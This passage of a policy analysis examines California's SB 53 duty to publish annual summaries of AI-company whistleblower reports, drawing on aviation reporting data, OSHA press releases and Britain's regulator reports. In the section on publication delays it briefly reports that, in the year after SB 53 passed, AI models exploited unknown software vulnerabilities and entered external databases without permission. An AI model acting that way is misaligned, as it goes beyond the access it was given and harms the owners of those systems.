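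Comparing a channel with others can help explain a fall in its reports. When reports to the smaller programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell in 2025, the foundation listed possible reasons, including the season, better compliance and better training, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less. AIN (2025) thought lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because reports through other channels remained high, with ASRS averaging about 11,000 a month. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the two systems cover different groups of people. If reports to the Attorney General fell while New York's portal kept receiving many, a legislator should suspect a problem with the Attorney General's channel before concluding that the companies had improved.

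ACSF (2026) treats trends in its two largest categories as meaningful because together they bring in hundreds of reports a year and have made up about 32% of the total for three years. Counts that large reduce the effect of chance, but their combined share could also stay at 32% if every kind of incident became twice as common and employees became half as likely to report each incident. The foundation seems aware of this, as it concludes that the data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but can't yet quantify how much risk has changed.

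### Surveys of AI company staff

One way to estimate the reporting rate is to ask employees what they have seen and whether they reported it. Public evidence from AI companies is limited so far.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page of its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, describes interviews with current and former employees and contractors at frontier companies. A large share of them did not know or understand their company's internal system. In an anonymous survey that AIWI also quotes, one insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. An employee who believed that might avoid the training and not learn what the law lets her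 report.

AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, or how it recruited them. "A large share" could therefore mean 6 people out of 10 or 60 out of 100, and people who distrust their employer may have been more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The interviews are good evidence that some staff are confused and afraid, but they can't provide a number for the equation.

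A newer survey by AIWI, developed with Coventry University, is more systematic. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. A five-minute core survey and a ten-minute extension cover concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the available channels. The university's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

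Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI needs other ways to exclude impostors. It recruits through what it calls verified entry points, asks small questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, and removes responses that contradict one another. These checks should keep out most casual impostors, but not a determined one who knows the industry.

The page could also put off cautious employees. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" at the top but explains further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion to detect false responses. It may mean only that it doesn't collect identifying metadata, which would be consistent with this monitoring, but the people most afraid of being identified are the most likely to notice the difference and leave.

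The results will help explain why employees stay silent. They will be less useful for estimating how many do, because employees choose whether to take part and every question is optional, including the one about their employer. Inviting a random sample of covered employees could reduce this problem, but only the companies have complete lists of them, and an invitation from the company would scare some people out of answering.

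Even an excellent survey would measure the share of people who report a situation, while the equation uses the share of situations that are reported. If six people see the same dangerous result and one reports it, the first rate is 17% and the second is 100%. To account for this, the survey would need a question about roughly how many colleagues knew about the same problem, without requesting details that identify it.

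Even a large survey can fail to measure how often safety incidents happen. NASA surveyed over 29,000 pilots for this purpose, instead of waiting for them to write in. According to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009), a review found that the results should not be used to measure rates or trends in safety. California's frontier developers probably have only a few thousand covered employees, so a survey of them would have to be much better designed to be useful.

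### Figures to publish beside the count

Some of the missing information already exists, and the rest would be fairly cheap to collect.

| Extra figure | How it helps | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of covered employees and of new frontier models | Separates growth of the industry from a change in reporting | Developers; published transparency reports |
| Number of disclosures made inside companies | Shows whether staff speak up at all | Developers |
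| Share of employees who know the channels and trust them | Gives a rough idea of whether the reporting rate is rising or falling | An independent survey |
| Known incidents that an employee had reported earlier | Allows a direct estimate of the reporting rate | The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services |
| Dates of new laws, publicity campaigns and known dismissals | Helps explain sudden changes | The Attorney General |

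The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that aviation safety rates typically divide accidents by departures, passengers or flight hours. AI has no equally good measure to divide by, since one model may be far riskier than another. But if reports rise from 5 to 10 while the number of covered employees goes from 1,000 to 2,000, a legislator at least knows that reports per employee haven't changed.

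The fourth figure would make it possible to estimate the total number of serious situations with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose that in one year the state learns of 10 serious situations from companies, journalists or outside researchers, and finds that employees had already reported 2 of them, which suggests a reporting rate of 20%. If employees reported 5 situations in total that year, including those 2, the estimated total is 5 divided by 0.2, or 25.

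With so few cases, the estimate is very rough. Finding 2 out of 10 is compatible with a reporting rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the true number of situations could be as high as 200. It could also be as low as 13, the number the state already knows about, counting the 2 on both lists once. The method also assumes that employees are as likely to report situations that become public as those that stay hidden, but they may well be more likely to report dramatic ones. The state could pool several years of data to narrow the range and make the estimate safer to publish. Adding random noise for privacy would make the calculation nearly worthless.

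Internal disclosures are probably the most useful addition for now, because large developers already have to share them with their directors every quarter. AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, the outcomes, the share that are anonymous, and the percentage of whistleblowers who later left. It cautions that a low number of reports "does not necessarily mean 'good'". According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics. The request has precedent. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies cited by AIWI, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

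Suppose the Attorney General receives no reports in a year, but the developers together receive 60 internal disclosures, most of which lead to some change. Employees are evidently speaking up, and the zero may mean that few of them needed to go to the state. If the developers also received no disclosures from their 900 covered employees, who were testing some of the world's most powerful models, it would be much harder to believe that nobody had seen anything worth reporting.

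## Judging whether publication improves safety

Nobody can yet test whether California's annual report makes AI safer, because the first one hasn't been published. The nearest evidence comes from Britain, where most official recipients of whistleblowers' reports have had to publish annual summaries since 2017, and from American workplace safety, where officials began publicising the worst offenders more widely in 2009. Conclusions about AI companies therefore have to be inferred from other industries, which are sometimes poor comparisons.

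### Four ways the figures might help

An employee who reads that officials acted on earlier reports may decide to send her own. Legislators may notice that the Attorney General's office is slow and press it to improve. Policymakers may learn which concerns keep coming up and write rules to address them. Companies may behave better because they know others are watching.

Britain and California started with different aims from this list. The British government wanted to "raise confidence among whistleblowers that their disclosures are taken seriously", according to *Guidance for Prescribed Persons* by the whistleblowing charity Protect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) mainly wanted to keep decision-makers informed about risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policies. California's report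 is therefore mainly for policymakers, while the British reports are at least partly for people considering a report of their own.

| Purpose | What the report must contain | Is California's required content enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage employees to report | What officials did about earlier reports, and how quickly | No, the office need not mention any action |
| Hold the authority to account | Reports still waiting, time taken, outcomes | Barely; legislators can see only whether the office reviewed anything |
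| Show which concerns recur | Reports by type of concern, over several years | No, unless the office chooses to give a breakdown |
| Make companies behave better | Companies' names, or enough detail for staff and customers to recognise them | No, a total names nobody |

If the Attorney General publishes only the sentence "We reviewed five reports," readers learn very little. Knowing that other people have called may slightly encourage an evaluator who is considering it, but the evaluator can't tell whether anyone looked at their evidence. A legislator can't tell how long the office took to handle the five reports or whether it left 20 more unread. A policymaker can't tell whether the reports were about biological weapons or a missing web page. Because the sentence doesn't identify any companies, each developer can assume the reports were about others.

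The model first report, which has lines for concerns, outcomes and waiting times, would serve the first three purposes reasonably well. It would do little to influence companies directly, because that probably depends on naming them.

### What happened when a regulator named offenders

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. Each release named the employer and described the violations and the fine. OSHA's head at the time, David Michaels, called this "regulation by shaming".

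Johnson (2017), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A factory that OSHA fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to end up in the newspaper. Managers couldn't easily aim below the cutoff, because OSHA never announced it. Johnson found no sign that penalties bunched on either side, or that workplaces just above the cutoff differed in other ways from those just below. Officials followed the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the probability of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. He left out two regions that seem to have ignored the rule.

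He then looked at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers were the most likely to have seen the story in a local paper or trade magazine. He measured their compliance using later inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, because inspections prompted by accidents or complaints would have singled out unusual workplaces. Over the three years after a press release, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at these workplaces, a 73% fall that implies a drop from about 2.3 to 0.6. Deaths and other serious accidents also triggered fewer inspections, so employers were probably making their workplaces safer as well as correcting their paperwork.

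The published version of Johnson (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more. In slides with the same title, Johnson (2022) reports that the effect reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, which improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. Counting more distant workplaces may explain part of the increase from 40 to 210. The study's design gives good reason to believe that the press releases worked, but less reason to trust the exact number of inspections.

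### Why the effect may not carry over to anonymous totals

California's annual report will lack most of what made OSHA's press releases effective. OSHA named an employer, described what inspectors found there, and sent the story to the local press soon after issuing the fine. The Attorney General will publish a statewide total, up to a year late, that may include unconfirmed reports. Under the July 2025 amendments, the public summaries were not to reveal which developer a report concerned.

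Workers seem to have been important to the effect. In the 2017 draft, employers improved substantially in areas where unions were strong but not at all where unions were weak. Johnson concludes that employers complied to avoid costly responses from their workers, such as demands for higher pay or safer conditions. AI researchers might have similar influence without a union, because companies compete hard to hire them and some might leave a company that was publicly named for a violation. This is a guess, and it applies only if staff can tell that their own employer committed the violation.

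The American Economic Association suggests that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect of press releases. It quotes Johnson as saying that workers at companies such as Google and Starbucks publicise bad practices on social media instead. National reporters already follow the leading AI developers closely, so a shortage of local news probably matters less for them.

Some of OSHA's effect may also have come from reminding managers that it existed. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they covered in 2016. A frontier developer with a large legal department is unlikely to need a similar reminder about California's Attorney General, particularly after the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. There are also too few frontier developers to repeat Johnson's study on them.

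### What Britain's annual reports changed

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS, 2017) introduced the British duty without an impact assessment. The minister responsible also decided against a provision for monitoring and reviewing it. So the government had no agreed way to judge whether the duty had succeeded, and no planned date for doing so.

The closest thing to an official evaluation came eight years later with *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the government commissioned from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. It draws on 67 publications, 35 interviews and six focus groups. The researchers interviewed representatives of 13 "prescribed persons", the legal term in Britain for these official recipients. The study gives no overall verdict on the framework and warns that its evidence leans towards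 complaints.

The officials disagreed about the annual reports. Some thought publication increased trust, transparency and awareness of their role. One called it "a completely pointless exercise". Another thought publication might have made the process more transparent, but believed trust came from the assurances in the organisation's guidance. Others didn't know what anyone did with the reports, or suspected few people read them. One official said the report informed the organisation's own activity.

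These are mostly the opinions of people who write the reports, and would-be whistleblowers are better judges of whether the reports inspire confidence. The evidence on this is thin and not encouraging. Grant Thornton's discussion of the annual reports mentions whistleblowers only as a focus group that doubted the accuracy of the figures. According to one of the publications it reviewed, the reports may affect trust, but the impact isn't measurable.

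The number of disclosures rose 28%, from 38,351 in the year to March 2020 to 48,972 two years later. This increase is hard to attribute to the annual reports because some bodies counted every disclosure while others counted only those that might qualify for legal protection. Three sectors also accounted for 96% of disclosures, and a single body dominated each sector, so changes at one or two organisations could move the national total a lot.

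British regulators' reports also left out much of what a nervous employee would want to read. The charity Protect reviewed four years of these reports and found that too many regulators gave little or no information about the action they took, even though the law requires a summary of it. Protect writes that reports that fully comply can give useful insight into whistleblowing in different sectors and prompt regulators to reflect on their own processes.

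Many British regulators never properly tried the kind of annual report most likely to work, so Britain's experience doesn't prove that annual reports fail to build trust. But it suggests that California's office will probably publish little about its actions unless someone insists, because SB 53 doesn't require it to. This is also an inference from other industries. Two of Grant Thornton's interviewees said the technology sector has no regulator of its own, so the British figures probably include very few reports about AI companies.

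### The case against publishing

A low total can reassure people who ought to worry. The Pensions Regulator, for example, reported 99.9% fewer disclosures in 2022/23 than the year before because it had changed its policy, but someone who saw only the two numbers might have thought that wrongdoing at pension schemes had almost stopped. Supporters of publication can reply that secrecy also reassures people, because a legislator who never hears about warnings has no reason to ask about them. That is a good reason to publish statistics with clear definitions and a count of unread reports, but a poor reason to publish a zero without explanation, which could do more harm than publishing nothing because it looks like an official finding that all is well.

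A high total can also raise the next one, because newspaper coverage prompts more people to report even if the models are no more dangerous. Campaigners might even encourage weak reports to push the number up. Supporters of publication would say that a new channel needs the publicity and that staff can sort the weak reports from the strong. They are probably right while reports are few, but a large number of weak reports could delay the staff in reaching a strong one.

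One British official complained that the annual report encouraged freedom-of-information requests from people trying to find whistleblowers. California exempts employees' reports from such requests, which should reduce this problem there.

Staff time is the weakest of the objections. BEIS expected the British duty to have no impact on the public sector. Most of the officials Grant Thornton spoke to said the effort was not an issue because they had few disclosures or already collected the information, though one found the work time-consuming. California's office will need extra time to check that small counts don't identify anyone, but it will have far fewer cases to describe than a large British regulator.

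The delay is more serious. If the office finishes its reviews at a steady rate through the year, the average concern will wait another six months before it appears in a total. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and got into external databases without permission. Because legislation takes a long time anyway, year-old information is still useful for lasting problems, such as companies that regularly skip tests. It is much less useful for a warning about one model that its developer may already have replaced. The office could publish figures every six months, though each edition would then contain even smaller counts.

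Finally, an annual report can't stop an urgent danger, though supporters would reply that it wasn't designed to. SB 53 has a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, but it applies to companies' incidents, not to employees' warnings. If an employee calls the hotline on a Friday evening to say that a model is about to give someone a working recipe for a pathogen, no deadline in SB 53 requires officials to pass the warning on before Monday. California should add one, whatever it does with the annual report.

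### What else could do the job

| Measure | Advantage over an annual total | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential briefings to legislators | Officials can discuss named companies and unproven concerns within days | The public can't check what legislators heard or did about it |
| Prompt public warnings | People can act before the harm happens | A warning may spread dangerous information or damage a company over a false claim |
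| Independent audits of company channels | An auditor can test whether the channel works | The auditor may depend on the company for fees and access |
| Company-published figures | They include concerns that never reach the state | Companies may discourage reports to keep the number low |
| Named enforcement actions | They have the best evidence of changing other companies' behaviour | Officials need a violation they can prove, and often the harm has already happened |

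Confidential briefings would be the easiest to start, since the Attorney General may already share employees' reports with the Legislature. A quarterly briefing for a few committee chairs would reduce the delay and allow much more detail than a published table, but the public would have to rely on those chairs to object if the office ignored a warning. The briefings should omit reporting employees' names, since sharing them more widely would not benefit those employees.

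A public warning makes sense when people can use it to protect themselves. For example, they can stop using a model that has been stealing its users' passwords. But if a model gives unusually good help with a pathogen, an announcement mostly helps attackers find it. In that case, officials should first contact the developer and the agencies that can respond.

Audits could find problems that counts of reports would miss. The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have covered companies' compliance with their own safety frameworks, but an auditor could also check reporting channels, for example by sending a made-up concern through the anonymous form and seeing whether a monthly update arrived. Some British employers told Grant Thornton that they regularly test their own channels to make sure they work for users. Regulators don't always need new powers to follow up on such findings.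 *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the UK government's guidance, says that regulators whose functions permit it can encourage organisations to adopt whistleblowing policies.

If each company's figures were published under its name, the company would be tempted to keep its number low. An auditor could reduce that temptation by checking the number against the underlying files.

Publicising enforcement against named companies has much stronger support than publishing anonymous totals as a way to make companies behave better. Johnson told Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy that OSHA's press releases brought "a large social benefit for a small cost". The AI equivalent would be a prompt announcement each time the state establishes that a developer broke its own safety framework, naming the company and describing what it did. Officials should establish the facts first, because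 naming a company on the strength of one employee's report would be unfair to the company and could expose the employee. It is unknown whether other AI developers would respond as the neighbouring workplaces did.

None of these measures makes the annual report redundant. Briefings are secret, audits and company figures are about companies, and enforcement actions show only the cases the state chose to pursue. Only the annual report could regularly show the public what the Attorney General's office does with the warnings it receives, so it is probably most useful for holding the office to account.

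### Judging the first three reports

California is due to have published three reports by January 2029. It could then continue publishing them for decades without anyone asking whether they help. Legislators could avoid that mistake, which Britain made, by deciding now, before they know the numbers, how to test the reports' effect.

| Purpose | Success by early 2029 | Failure by early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
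| Encourage employees to report | More covered employees than in 2027 expect officials to act on a report, and some who reported say the published outcomes influenced them | Expectations haven't risen, or employees say the figures put them off |
| Hold the authority to account | The office has fixed at least one delay or omission that legislators noticed in a report | No legislator has asked a question about any of the three |
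| Show which concerns recur | At least one bill, rule or official guideline responds to a pattern in the figures | Nobody can name a decision that the figures influenced |
| Make companies behave better | A developer changes a practice and outside evidence links the change to the report | No result would be conclusive with so few companies |

These tests deliberately leave out the total number of reports, because a rise or a fall could be good or bad news. Most of the other evidence is easy to collect. Hotline staff could ask callers how they heard about the channel and whether they had seen an annual report, and make clear that they needn't answer. The survey is harder, because someone independent has to run it early in 2027. If it starts in 2029, there will be no baseline to show whether employees' confidence has changed.

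Publication should count as a failure if a company uses the figures to identify an employee who reported, whatever else happens. The office should then remove the details at once, even if legislators found them useful.

If the reports pass only the accountability test, they are still worth a few days of staff time a year, and the office could shorten them to the figures legislators use. If they fail every test that can give a clear answer, the Legislature should replace them with confidential briefings and a public record of their dates.
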